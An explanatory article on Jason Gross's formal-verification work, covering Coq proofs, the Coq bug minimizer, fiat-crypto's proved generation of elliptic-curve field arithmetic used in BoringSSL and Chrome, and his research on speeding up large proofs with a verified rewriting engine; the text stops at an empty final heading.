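# Jason Gross's work on fiat-crypto and fast machine-checked proofs, and how it led to Theorem

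## Jason Gross and the cost of machine-checked proof

Jason Gross is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, for every input the description covers. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he helped build fiat-crypto, a program that generates cryptographic code along with a proof that the code is correct. Google's Chrome browser uses some of the code it generates. He also helps maintain Rocq, formerly named Coq, the software in which he built those proofs. In 2025 he co-founded Theorem, a company that uses AI to write proofs about software. By then he had spent more than a decade on the problem Theorem wants to solve with AI, which is how much time and effort such proofs take. In an online profile, Gross says fiat-crypto and his many Coq bug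 reports taught him that proof assistants, the programs in which people build and check proofs, are "systematically slow". He connects this slowness to whether verified security can spread as fast as new software.

### Programs, specifications and proofs

A programmer might write a function for the absolute value of a 32-bit integer x that returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. This function gives the wrong answer for one input out of about 4.3 billion. The 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart, and on ordinary hardware negating it gives the same negative number back. A tester who tries 5, −5, 0 and a few thousand random numbers will almost certainly miss the bug.

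Formal verification begins with a specification, a precise description of what the program will be proved to do. Here it could be that for every 32-bit integer x, the result is at least zero and equals either x or −x. Anyone who tries to prove this will succeed when x is zero or more, but will find that the proof fails for the lowest negative number. The programmer must then change the code or exclude that input from the specification, in which case callers at least know about the restriction.

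A computer could try all 4.3 billion inputs of this function in seconds. A function with two 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. A proof doesn't have to try each input, because it treats x as an unknown and reasons about all its values together. Donaldson (2026), who left verification for random testing, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark in the memoir *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

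The guarantee depends on everything the proof takes for granted, which is called the trusted base. The specification has to be strict enough. If it required only a result of at least zero, a function that always returned 7 would pass. The compiler that turns the program into machine code has to be correct, and so does the software that checks the proof. The trusted base can also include parts of the program itself. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that became the best-known verified program. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, lists 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine.

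### How a proof assistant works

Proofs about programs are long and mostly tedious, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant therefore checks every step by machine. Coq is one. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, is another, and so is Lean, which is popular in AI work on mathematics. This is a complete Coq proof that n + 0 = n for every natural number n:

```
Theorem add_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
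Proof.
  intros n. induction n as [| k IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The statement needs a proof, obvious as it looks, because Coq starts with only the definition of addition. In Coq, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another number k, written `S k`. Addition has two rules: 0 + m is m, and S k + m is S (k + m). Which rule applies depends on the first number, so Coq can simplify 0 + n to n immediately, but it can't simplify n + 0 until n is given as either 0 or S k.

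The words between `Proof` and `Qed` are tactics, commands that each build part of the proof. `intros n` picks an arbitrary n. `induction` splits the problem into two goals. The first is to prove the claim for 0, and the second is to prove it for S k, assuming that k + 0 = k. This assumption is named `IH`. `reflexivity` proves the first goal by computing 0 + 0 and checking that the result matches the right side, 0. For the second goal, `simpl` applies the addition rule to turn S k + 0 into S (k + 0), and `rewrite IH` replaces k + 0 with k, so both sides are S k.

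As the tactics run, they build a full formal proof in a small, rigid core language. At `Qed`, Coq passes that proof to its kernel, a comparatively small program that checks whether it proves the stated theorem. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but the tactics aren't part of the trusted base, because the kernel, which is, will reject any invalid proof they produce. Donaldson points out that, for the same reason, nobody has to trust an AI system that writes proofs, though somebody still has to read the theorem statement and the definitions behind it carefully.

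### Why verified software stayed rare

Useful programs need far longer proofs than this one. Verification "has historically required years of expert effort", according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, and the landmark projects support this. The seL4 team wrote about 200,000 lines of proof material in Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines for each line of code. CompCert, a C compiler written and verified in Coq, needed less proof for its size. Of its 42,000 lines, Donaldson counts around 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the meaning of the languages, and 32,000 for the correctness proof, or a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler.

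Estimates of the labour behind seL4 vary with what they include. Trustworthy Systems puts it at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and a good deal of new research and tools. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, gives about 12 person-years and $350 per line, and concludes that most systems could not justify that cost. Much of the difference is research and tooling that a second project could reuse.

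Theorem surveyed these costs itself in an appendix to Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a post of February 2026. It collected large projects from 2008 to 2022 with usable published data and found a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year. This counts only lines of the program itself, while the person-years cover code, specification and proof. Theorem also states that proofs and specifications outweigh the code by "almost an order of magnitude". The median does not seem skewed to make human work look slow, though Theorem would gain from that because it sells automated proof. By the same definition, seL4 comes to roughly 350 lines per person-year on the long count and 700 on the short one, and CompCert, at about three person-years, to around 2,000, all below the median. Theorem warns that the projects differ in subject and proof assistant, which makes the median rough.

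*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, collects studies of seL4 which found that effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof, and that the length of the proof rises with the square of the size of the property. If that holds elsewhere, doubling the size of a property's specification quadruples the work. This is why the designers of the larger system on top of seL4 split it into small modules with simple specifications.

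When a program changes, its proof has to change too. The seL4 developers once added a feature called reply capabilities, which touched less than 5% of the code. Repairing the proofs took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Unfinished proofs are also hard to plan for. Donaldson describes how one small lemma can turn out to need an extra condition, which the prover must then add to every theorem that uses it.

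The proofs have not become shorter since. *SafeJIT* (2026), on a verified just-in-time compiler (one that translates a program into machine code while the program runs), reports 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 75 to 1. That total includes separate proofs for two kinds of processor, each with 34 to 41 lines per line of C, which is well above seL4's ratio. On the evidence of this project, any saving from AI has to come from making each line of proof less work to write and check.

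### From MIT to the Coq team

According to his CV, Gross earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics from MIT (2009 to 2013) and completed a doctorate in computer science there in 2021 under Adam Chlipala. In April 2012, while an undergraduate, he began entering a large amount of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, into Coq. His master's thesis was on verified parsers, programs that turn text into structured data. His doctoral thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale*, was on why big proofs take computers so long.

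Gross spent two summers at Google during his doctorate. In 2016 he wrote low-level routines for elliptic-curve cryptography with proofs of their correctness, and in 2018 he worked on getting proved code into BoringSSL, the company's cryptography library. He had also interned at Microsoft Research in 2014, working on proofs about small assembly programs. He was a teaching assistant for MIT's performance engineering course, where he took students through the machine code that an optimising compiler produces.

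By his own count, Gross has filed more Coq bug reports than anyone else since he started in 2012, and in June 2021 he joined its core development team. His job was to stress-test Coq, keep old proofs working on new versions, research the slowness that limits large proofs, and maintain a tool he had written years earlier to save himself work.

### The bug minimizer

A bug in a proof assistant usually shows up in the middle of a large project. The Coq developers cannot do much with thousands of lines and an error message, so they want the shortest file that still produces the error. Gross had been making such files by hand, some of them from his category theory library. *Coq Bug Minimizer* (Gross, 2015) presented a script that did most of this automatically. It made a change, ran Coq again, and kept the change if the error was still there. The script was slow because its running time grew roughly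 with the cube of the number of lines. A thousand lines took a few minutes, 5,000 lines a few hours, and 40,000 lines a few weeks.

The later version handles a second situation, in which the fault lies in a proposed change to Coq. Before accepting a change, the developers try it on a collection of outside projects, fiat-crypto among them. If one breaks, somebody has to download it, wait minutes or hours for it to compile, and work out what its authors were doing. Gross, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants*, describe how the tool takes over most of this once a developer asks for it in a comment:

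1. It fetches Coq with and without the proposed change and builds the failing project under both. Wrappers around the Coq programs log how the project calls them, which reveals the failing file and the settings it needs.
2. It deletes everything after the line with the error. Nothing in a Coq file can depend on a later line, so this costs nothing.
3. It replaces proofs with `Admitted`, a command that makes Coq accept a statement without proof. Proofs are the slowest part of almost every Coq file, so every later trial runs faster.
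4. Moving upwards from the error, it removes one definition or lemma at a time and runs Coq again. A deletion stays if the file still works on the old Coq and still fails on the new one with a matching message.
5. It copies an imported file into the test file in place of the import, and goes back to deleting. It repeats this until, if all goes well, the file needs only Coq's standard library.

In the paper's worked example, a file imports a small library, defines the constants zero to three, and fails when it uses a tactic called `crush`. The tool removes two of the constants, copies the library's code into the file, and removes the two library tactics that aren't involved in the failure, leaving four lines.

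Removing a line often changes numbers or generated names in the error message without changing its cause, so the tool ignores most such differences when comparing messages. If it ignored too much, it could leave a smaller file that has a different bug. Copying files together can also cause problems, because importing a Coq file can silently change settings that affect everything after it. Gross and colleagues know of no general solution, so the tool tries the copied text in more than one place.

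They evaluated it on 191 runs from 51 proposed changes to Coq, leaving out changes Gross had opened himself because most of those were tests of the tool. It produced a smaller file in 75% of runs. Outside dependencies were recorded for 47 of the successful runs, and 42 of those (89%) gave a file with none. Half the successful runs finished in under 20 minutes, though the longest took 20 hours. The 42 standalone files had a median length of about 114 lines and an average of 270. On average they were a third the size of the relevant code at the start, and three quarters of them compiled in under half a second.

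Many of the failures were mundane, such as expired downloads or misread error messages. Four runs looped forever. Each run had a six-hour limit before an automatic restart. If a single trial takes more than 20 seconds, that limit allows only about a thousand trials, which is sometimes too few to make progress.

The success rate is hard to generalize to other settings. There was no standard benchmark, and the developers kept fixing the same failures they were counting, so a rerun would give different and probably better numbers. They also did not measure how much sooner anyone fixed a bug. The figures do show that the tool worked in daily use on real projects.

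## How fiat-crypto generates proved code, and where that code runs

When a browser opens a secure connection, it first agrees on a secret key with the server. Most browsers do this with elliptic-curve cryptography, in which both sides calculate with points on a curve. The coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large prime, so only the remainder after dividing by the prime matters. The two most widely used curves are Curve25519, with the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and P-256, with the prime 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1. Processors work on 32 or 64 bits at a time, so a program has to split each number into several pieces, called limbs, and build addition and multiplication out of operations on limbs. This arithmetic, called field arithmetic, takes up most of the running time, so experts wrote it by hand in C or assembly, starting over for each prime and each kind of processor.

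*Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced fiat-crypto, lists 26 bugs in code of this kind. About two thirds came from splitting numbers into limbs, and attackers could exploit at least two of those. In one program, a carry went to the wrong variable on one of 16,184 repetitive handwritten lines.

In the slides for their 2019 talk, Erbsen and colleagues quoted a discussion of the code for P-256 multiplication in OpenSSL, the library from which Google derived BoringSSL. According to comments in the code, no value would overflow, or outgrow its machine word, but somebody reported that the comments were wrong. The author replied, "Got math wrong :-(", and attached a fix, which was also wrong. The next version had passed about six billion random tests, and the reviewer concluded that no "low-hanging bugs" were left.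 The tests gave only modest assurance, because they covered a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of 256-bit inputs.

### From a prime to a program

Other teams had already proved some handwritten code correct, but they had to repeat much of the work for each prime. One project needed 27 times as many annotations for multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 as modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, though both programs used the same method. For fiat-crypto, Andres Erbsen, Jade Philipoom, Jason Gross, Robert Sloan and Adam Chlipala instead proved the method correct once, for any suitable prime, and had a program derive the code for each one.

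A small prime shows what that code has to do. Take p = 2¹⁰ − 3 = 1021 and limbs of five bits, so that every number is a low limb plus 32 times a high limb. To multiply 1000 = 8 + 31·32 by 900 = 4 + 28·32, the program multiplies each limb of one number by each limb of the other, as in long multiplication, and adds up the products that have the same weight:

| Weight | Products | Total |
|---|---|---|
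| 1 | 8·4 | 32 |
| 32 | 8·28 + 31·4 | 348 |
| 1024 | 31·28 | 868 |

That makes three limbs, but there is room for only two. Since 1024 is 1021 + 3, it has the same remainder as 3 modulo 1021. The program can therefore replace 868·1024 with 868·3 = 2604 and add this to the lowest limb, which leaves limbs of 2636 and 348. This reduces the number without dividing by 1021, which is why designers of curves like primes just below a power of two.

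Both limbs are far above 31, so the program carries. Since 2636 = 82·32 + 12, it keeps 12 in the low limb and adds 82 to the high limb, making 430. Since 430 = 13·32 + 14, it keeps 14 in the high limb and carries 13 out of the top. Each unit carried out is worth 1024, which is congruent to 3 modulo 1021, so the program adds 3·13 = 39 to the low limb, making 51. Since 51 = 32 + 19, one last carry leaves 19 in the low limb and 15 in the high limb. The answer is 19 + 15·32 = 499, which is correct because 900,000 = 881·1021 + 499.

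In fiat-crypto's general version, a number is a list of pairs, each with a weight and a value. For example, the list (1, 8), (32, 31) represents 1000, because 1 × 8 + 32 × 31 = 1000. To multiply two lists, the algorithm multiplies every pair in one by every pair in the other, weights with weights and values with values. The weights can come in any order and can repeat, as long as the total is right. This keeps the proof short. It takes a few tactics, works by induction on the list, and doesn't depend on a particular prime, limb size or processor. A separate function, with its own proof, then puts each product in its proper limb.

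A program that built such lists while it ran would be far too slow. Once the user has fixed the prime and the limb sizes, though, the values are the only unknowns, and fiat-crypto can do everything else in advance. This is partial evaluation. For the prime 1021 it would leave something like this:

```
r0   = a0*b0 + 3*(a1*b1)
r1   = a0*b1 + a1*b0
s1   = r1 + (r0 >> 5)
s0   = (r0 & 31) + 3*(s1 >> 5)
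out0 = s0 & 31
out1 = (s1 & 31) + (s0 >> 5)
```

Here `>> 5` divides by 32 and drops the remainder, and `& 31` keeps only the remainder. The lists and weights are gone, and the remaining code is close to what an expert would write. At first the team used Coq's built-in simplification for this step. By 2020 it had switched to a purpose-built compiler, also proved correct in Coq.

Up to this point the proofs treat every value as a whole number of unlimited size. The next stage works out the range of every intermediate value from the possible ranges of the inputs. Suppose the example's low limbs are at most 31 and its high limbs at most 39. Then `r0` is at most 31·31 + 3·39·39 = 5524, and no other value can be larger, so every value fits in a 16-bit word, though not in an 8-bit one. The outputs also stay within 31 and 39, so they can go straight into another multiplication. Erbsen and colleagues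 think the OpenSSL author did this kind of calculation with pencil and paper. Fiat-crypto does it with a proved procedure, and gives the user no code if the ranges don't fit.

Finally, a short printing program writes the result in an ordinary programming language. According to Rocq Prover's *coq-fiat-crypto* page, the current package can produce C, Rust, Zig, Go and a research language called bedrock2. Someone still has to choose the number of limbs and the order of the carries, and for their tests the team used a Python script to do this. Nobody has to trust the script, because a bad choice can make the code slow or stop the generator, but can't produce wrong arithmetic.

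### Curve25519 and P-256

The method for 2²⁵⁵ − 19 is the same as for 1021, with 19 in place of 3. On a 64-bit processor the code uses five limbs of 51 bits. Five times 51 is 255, so the products that need folding back begin exactly at a limb boundary. If the two numbers have limbs f0 to f4 and g0 to g4, the lowest limb of the product before carrying is:

```
f0*g0 + 19*(f1*g4 + f2*g3 + f3*g2 + f4*g1)
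```

On a 32-bit processor, ten limbs hold the 255 bits, an average of 25.5 each, so the limbs alternate between 26 and 25 bits. Multiplying two limbs of weight 2²⁶ gives a product of weight 2⁵², but the nearest limb has weight 2⁵¹, so the program has to double the value. Some of the hundred products need a factor of 2, some 19, and some 38. Fiat-crypto derives these factors from the weights, and the range calculation then confirms that the sums fit in 64 bits.

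Folding works badly for P-256 because its prime is about 2²²⁴ below 2²⁵⁶, so each fold would shorten a double-length product by only about 32 bits. Fiat-crypto instead uses Montgomery's method, which clears limbs starting from the lowest. Suppose a program has to divide 900 by 32 modulo 1021. The number 900 is not a multiple of 32, but adding multiples of 1021 doesn't change the remainder, and 900 + 12·1021 = 13,152 = 411·32, so the answer is 411. The division needs no arithmetic, because the lowest limb is now zero and the program drops it. Finding the multiplier, here 12, takes one small multiplication.

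Clearing every limb in this way divides the product by some number R. To compensate, the program stores each number a as aR. Multiplying aR by bR and dividing by R gives abR, which is the product ab in the same form.

According to the rough timeline in the slides, the team spent many months trying other ways to represent numbers, then wrote the list version with its proofs in one evening. After that, most of the effort went into the machinery rather than the mathematics. Getting Coq to do the partial evaluation took many months, and the range calculation took a couple of months. The Montgomery proof took several days, and redoing it after a reorganisation took another evening.

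### How fast the code was

Erbsen and colleagues first measured X25519, the key exchange based on Curve25519, on an Intel Broadwell processor. The figures are processor cycles for one multiplication of a point by a secret number, so lower is better:

| Implementation | Cycles |
|---|---|
| amd64-64, assembly | 151,586 |
| fiat-crypto with an extra optimisation, 64-bit C | 152,195 |
| sandy2x, assembly | 154,313 |
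| HACL\*, another verified library, 64-bit | 154,982 |
| donna64, handwritten 64-bit C | 168,502 |
| fiat-crypto, 64-bit C | 174,637 |
| fiat-crypto, 32-bit C | 310,585 |
| donna32, handwritten 32-bit C | 529,812 |

The standard 64-bit output was about 4% slower than the best handwritten C. The faster version computed (19·a)·b instead of 19·(a·b), which avoids a slow 128-bit multiplication. The team had added this trick only for this prime and proved that it didn't change the result. They warned that a different compiler or processor could change the order of the top five.

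For P-256, they timed the addition of two points. Compiled with Clang, OpenSSL's handwritten C took 1,151 cycles and the generated code took 1,343. The generated code took 1,143 cycles with its best compiler. OpenSSL's handwritten assembly took only about 550 to 650.

In the widest test, the team generated code for 80 primes collected from the archives of a mailing list on elliptic curves. They ran the 64-bit code on an Intel Haswell processor and the 32-bit code on the ARM chip in a Nexus 4 phone. The generated code was between 1.25 and 10 times as fast as code using GMP, a general library for large numbers. Specialised code should be faster than GMP, which has to handle any modulus, but nobody had written specialised code for most of these primes. For a few of the larger primes, the generator failed in some configurations because Coq ran out of time or memory.

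The abstract of the 2019 paper calls the output "the fastest-known C code". In the abridged 2020 version, Erbsen and colleagues changed this to "highly competitive C code", which fits the P-256 results better.

### What users still have to trust

The proof covers the steps from arithmetic modulo a prime to a list of simple machine-like operations. It doesn't cover the program that prints those operations as C, or the C compiler. When the team first ran the P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because the GCC 7.1.1 compiler had translated it incorrectly. Another compiler, Clang 4.0, crashed on the code.

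Even when code is correct, an attacker can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long a calculation takes. The generated code has no branches or memory accesses that depend on secret data, which is the usual defence, but a compiler could introduce some. Erbsen and colleagues assumed that popular compilers don't, apart from occasional bugs. Correct code also doesn't protect against mathematical weaknesses in the algorithm itself. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced such weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography in December 2026, without naming any algorithms.

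Later work removed the C compiler from the trusted base for some uses. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023), which Gross co-wrote, describes a program that produces assembly code by random search. The program starts with a correct version, changes an instruction or the order of operations, times both versions on the actual processor, keeps the faster one, and repeats. A checker then compares the final assembly with fiat-crypto's list of operations. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Coq, so the arithmetic's correctness doesn't depend on the search. Across nine primes and eight processors, the generated code was on average 1.42 times as fast as GCC's output and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's.

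So the smaller trusted base came with a gain in speed, though only for x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. The Coq theorem covers what the assembly computes but not how long it takes. Kuepper and colleagues argue that the search only applies changes that can't make the timing depend on secrets.

The other route goes through bedrock2, a small C-like language with a compiler proved correct in Coq. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) uses it with fiat-crypto to prove all the software on a small demonstration server correct, down to the machine code. The server's only function is to switch one bit of state on or off when it receives an authenticated message, but its proof does not rely on any compiler, or on any checking tool other than Coq's kernel.

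### Where the code runs

BoringSSL's developers began with the 32-bit code for Curve25519, which went into Chrome 64 in January 2018. P-256 followed in Chrome 65. On 64-bit processors, BoringSSL had been using the amd64-64 assembly code from the table above. Its developers wanted to speed up some operations with lookup tables, but had not thought the speedup worth the work of changing and reviewing the assembly. They generated new C code with fiat-crypto, without consulting the fiat-crypto team, and added the tables by hand. The new code was more than twice as fast, and they dropped the assembly. Most of that gain must have come from the tables, since the arithmetic alone ran at about the same speed in both versions.

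In a conference talk, *Fiat Cryptography*, Chlipala (2022) listed this speedup among the reasons for adoption, along with a general fear of bugs and the chance to get versions nobody had bothered to write, such as P-256 for 32-bit processors. He doubted that the small trusted base had persuaded many practitioners, and said they may have "just wanted a new kind of compiler". If so, the proofs helped mainly by letting a small academic team build a compiler that Google could rely on.

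According to its current notes, BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* directory contains assembly from CryptOpt and generated C for field arithmetic on both curves, which is used for X25519, Ed25519 signatures and P-256 operations. The developers edited the assembly by hand so that debugging tools could follow it, then ran the proved checker on the edited files. They also edit some of the generated 64-bit C to use each platform's own instructions for addition with carry, but the notes don't mention a similar check for those edits. The code for adding and doubling P-256 points now comes from bedrock2, whose files were not yet in BoringSSL in April 2024. The developers translate the bedrock2 code to C, so users must still trust an ordinary compiler. The P-256 field arithmetic code varies by platform, and on some platforms it is assembly.

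In 2019 Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of all HTTPS connections from browsers used their code. Chrome had about 60% of the market, and about 90% of connections used one of the two curves, which gives 54%. In 2022 Chlipala put the figure at "probably over 95%". He cited a web page by Erbsen on adoption but showed no calculation. Kuepper and colleagues write that all major browsers and mobile platforms had adopted fiat-crypto for small parts of their secure connections. If that is right, most browser connections use it. But the total could exceed 95% only if the two curves' share had also risen from 90%, so Chlipala's figure is best read as the project's own estimate.

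Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2022 talk includes a count that supports the looser claim of "trillions" of connections. The claim is plausible, since a billion people opening three connections a day would open about a trillion in a year. The generated code does only a small part of the work for each connection, mostly when the connection starts.

Gross's own share is harder to establish, because the paper doesn't divide the work among its five authors. He is listed third. Besides CryptOpt and his two summers at Google, the evidence includes his name on the Rust version of the code, which Rust Digger's *fiat-crypto* (2020) entry shows with an update in June 2025. He did not co-write the 2024 server paper. The most specific evidence is an early note in BoringSSL. Coq could not finish generating the subtraction code for P-256 within a week, and the note directs readers to an experimental branch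 of Gross's that could. That branch was faster partly because the step that specialised its templates was not proved correct, though the templates themselves still were.

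## Why large proofs ran slowly in Coq, and how Gross sped them up

With fiat-crypto, people don't have to write a new proof for each prime, but the computer still has to build one, and for larger primes this could take hours or weeks. Gross (2021) tried to explain why in his thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale*. The announcement of his defence, *Ph.D. Defense of Jason Gross on Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems*, gave the thesis a second title, "Why is Coq so Slow‽ and How Do We Fix It?"

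When people write proofs by hand, the time Coq needs often grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and the writing takes most of the effort. Automation removes most of that writing for new code that resembles old code, but Coq's running time then tends to grow much faster than the size of the problem. Gross knew of no earlier systematic research on this.

### Subtraction in fiat-crypto

One of his main examples is the subtraction code in an early version of fiat-crypto. The generated code has three lines per limb, so even the largest case has only 51 lines. Generating it with a proof took:

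| Limbs | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 14 seconds |
| 4 | just under a minute |
| 8 | about 20 hours |
| 17 | over 4 million years (extrapolated) |

On the curve Gross fitted to his measurements, each extra limb multiplies the time by about 11.

In the largest runs Gross measured, producing the code took 14 seconds out of about 211 hours. Coq spent the rest confirming that the code matched the output of the proved generator. To compare two expressions, Coq replaces names with their definitions until both sides look the same, and it has to choose which name to replace first. Suppose it is comparing id(100!) with 100!, where id returns its input unchanged. If Coq expands id first, both sides are 100! and it can stop. If it expands the factorial first, it has to build a 158-digit number out of successors of 0, which no computer could finish.

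In fiat-crypto, Coq was making the wrong choice. Gross fixed this with one line that made Coq leave the definition fiat-crypto used for naming intermediate results until last. His new fitted curve gives about four minutes for 17 limbs. The time still grew exponentially, by about 21% per limb, but he judged that good enough. To find that line, he had needed a profiler, which Coq lacked when he began his doctorate, and undocumented knowledge of Coq's internals that he had picked up over years of use.

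### What predicts the running time

From fiat-crypto, his category theory library and his verified parsers, Gross concluded that most slow cases grow with at least one of four measures:

- **The size of the statement.** To prove that many statements all hold, Coq joins them one at a time, and each join stores everything joined so far. Joining 1,000 trivial statements stores about 500,000 copies.
- **The size of the proof.** Coq has to read the whole proof, so a longer one takes longer. A short proof can also be slow if checking it sets off a long computation, as with 100!.
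- **The number of bound variables**, meaning names that a function or a `let` introduces. If Coq does a little work on every earlier name each time it meets a new one, ten times as many names take a hundred times as long. Gross found this pattern in name lookup, renaming, substitution and several other places.
- **The number of nested layers of abstraction**, where each definition builds on others.

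These are rules of thumb, and Gross doesn't claim the list is complete. He notes that the total size of a proof sometimes mattered surprisingly little.

The category theory library shows how much nested layers can slow Coq down. One theorem in it generalises a fact from programming, that a function of two inputs can be rewritten as a function that takes the first input and returns a function of the second. The definitions behind it have seven parts, and each part has only one possible form. Coq still took nearly two seconds to check them, over 200 times as long as for the same structure without the category theory.

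One statement Gross had to prove was about 24 lines long. When he expanded a single definition in it, it grew to about 254 lines, because proofs inside that definition carried full copies of the objects they were about. If he split the statement into its parts before expanding the definition, Coq proved each part in under a tenth of a second. Expanding first made the check take about five times as long.

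Gross cut the compile time of the whole library from about 16 minutes to about 8 by changing one definition. The library's definition of a category had taken two pieces of information as parameters, which later definitions had to repeat. He moved one of them inside the definition.

### Why rewriting one step at a time is slow

Fiat-crypto's biggest problem was rewriting, which means using a proved rule to replace part of an expression with an equal one. Turning a general template into code for one prime takes a great many rewriting steps.

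The rule n + 0 = n simplifies x + 0 + 0 + … + 0 to x by removing one zero at a time, and Coq's ordinary tactics write a proof for each step. If each step records the whole remaining expression, a proof for 1,000 zeros stores about 1,000 + 999 + … + 1 = 500,500 pieces, although the original expression has only about 1,000. With 10,000 zeros, the proof stores about 50 million.

In *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine* (2022), Gross, Erbsen and colleagues measured this on expressions with many nested names. Coq's kernel took one second to check the finished proof for 250 names, and their fitted curve gives 100 seconds for 2,500. Building the proof took even longer. With one tactic, the time grew with the cube of the number of names even when no rule applied, because the tactic did a lot of preparation for each possible match before finding that the match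 failed.

Storing repeated parts only once would help, but not enough. For every `let` in a proof, Coq substitutes the named value into the statement, even if the name doesn't occur there. Checking can therefore take quadratic time even when the proof is as short as possible. As far as Gross and his co-authors could tell, fixing this would need deep changes to Coq.

An extended version of the paper, Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine*, gives times for two of Coq's built-in tactics on fiat-crypto's template for primes like 2²⁵⁵ − 19:

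| Limbs | `setoid_rewrite` | `rewrite_strat` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| 4 | out of memory | 70 minutes |
| 5 | | 11 hours (extrapolated) |
| 10 | | 6,000 years (extrapolated) |
| 17 | | 1,000 times the age of the universe (extrapolated) |

The last two rows are extrapolated from only four measured sizes, so they show little more than that Coq would effectively never finish. The five-limb figure is more reliable because it is just one step beyond the measurements. Five limbs is also the size Curve25519 needs on a 64-bit processor.

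The 2019 version of fiat-crypto worked because the team had avoided these tactics. They used Coq's built-in evaluator instead, which is fast but doesn't apply rules that users have proved. To get good results from it, they had to write their functions in continuation-passing style, where each function takes the rest of the computation as an extra input. This made the proofs so awkward that at one point they had written most of the algorithms twice, once in this style and once in the ordinary one, and proved the two versions equal. Even then, the generator timed out on P-384, the third most widely used curve.

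### Proof by reflection

Gross and his co-authors avoided the problem by using an established technique called proof by reflection, in which one proves once that a procedure is correct and then runs it. Gross introduces it with the example of proving that 2,000 is even. Without reflection, Coq can prove this from the rules that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even if n is. That proof takes about 1,000 steps, each of which records the current number, and it took Coq 1.8 seconds.

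The alternative is to write a small function that subtracts two at a time and returns true if it reaches 0, then prove once that any number for which it returns true is even. To prove that 2,000 is even, the kernel runs the function and applies the theorem. This took 0.004 seconds. The kernel can already run functions as part of checking a proof, so the proof doesn't need to list the steps.

For a billion, written as a product of nine tens, even this method took over three minutes, because the function had to count down from a billion. Checking the expression instead of its value is much faster, since a product is even if either factor is. But a Coq function that receives a number can't detect whether it was written as a product, so it needs the expression as a syntax tree.

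### How the rewriting engine works

The rewriting engine applies the same idea to rewriting in general. Gross wrote most of the code, starting from a prototype by Erbsen. Klaus Aehlig, Florian Haftmann and Tobias Nipkow had already built a similar engine for Isabelle, but it relied on an outside compiler that users had to trust. The new engine could run inside Coq's kernel.

A user gives the engine a list of proved theorems, and a command called `Make` turns them into a rewriter. In one example, a function multiplies each item in a list by its position, counting from 0, and returns the running totals with the latest first. The rewriter specialises it to a list of four unknown numbers, a, b, c and d:

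```
t1 = b + 2*c
t2 = t1 + 3*d
return [t2, t1, b, 0]
```

The list operations are gone, and so are the multiplications by 0 and 1.

The first step is to turn the expression into a syntax tree. Tactics that do this piece by piece tend to be slow or complicated, especially when the expression contains bound variables. Gross compared 19 methods in his thesis, including one that he, Erbsen and Chlipala had published in 2018 as *Reification by Parametricity*. Its core fits in two lines of tactic code. Given 3·(x + 0), it replaces the multiplication and the addition with blanks to make a template. Filling the blanks with real multiplication and addition gives back the original expression, while filling them with functions that build "times" and "plus" nodes gives the syntax tree (numbers are handled similarly). Coq has built-in operations for making and filling the template, so no tactic has to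 process the expression piece by piece.

Next, the rewriter has to find the rules that apply. Trying every rule at every point would repeat a lot of work, so `Make` combines the rules into one decision tree. With the rules n + 0 = n and first(x, y) = x, for example, the rewriter looks at the operation once. If it is an addition, the rewriter checks whether the second number is 0, and if it is `first`, it checks for a pair. The tree needs no proof because the engine's proof covers what happens when a rule is applied, so a bad tree can only make the rewriter miss a chance to apply one.

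The engine keeps shared subexpressions shared while it evaluates. If y₁ = x + x, y₂ = y₁ + y₁ and so on, then y₃₀ is a sum of about a billion copies of x. When the team ran the older generator on P-256, it finished in about 15 seconds if it kept the names, but ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine if it replaced them with their values. The new engine also moves names to the front of the expression, where they can't come between a function and the data it works on.

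Some rules hold only under a condition. For example, adding 0 to a number produces no carry if the number fits in 64 bits. The engine can't work out whether such conditions hold while rewriting, so fiat-crypto first runs its proved range calculation and attaches the resulting bounds to each variable. Checking the condition then only requires comparing known numbers.

The underlying theorem is that, for every syntax tree, the rewritten tree has the same value as the original. For each new prime, Coq runs the rewriter and applies the theorem.

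### How much faster it was

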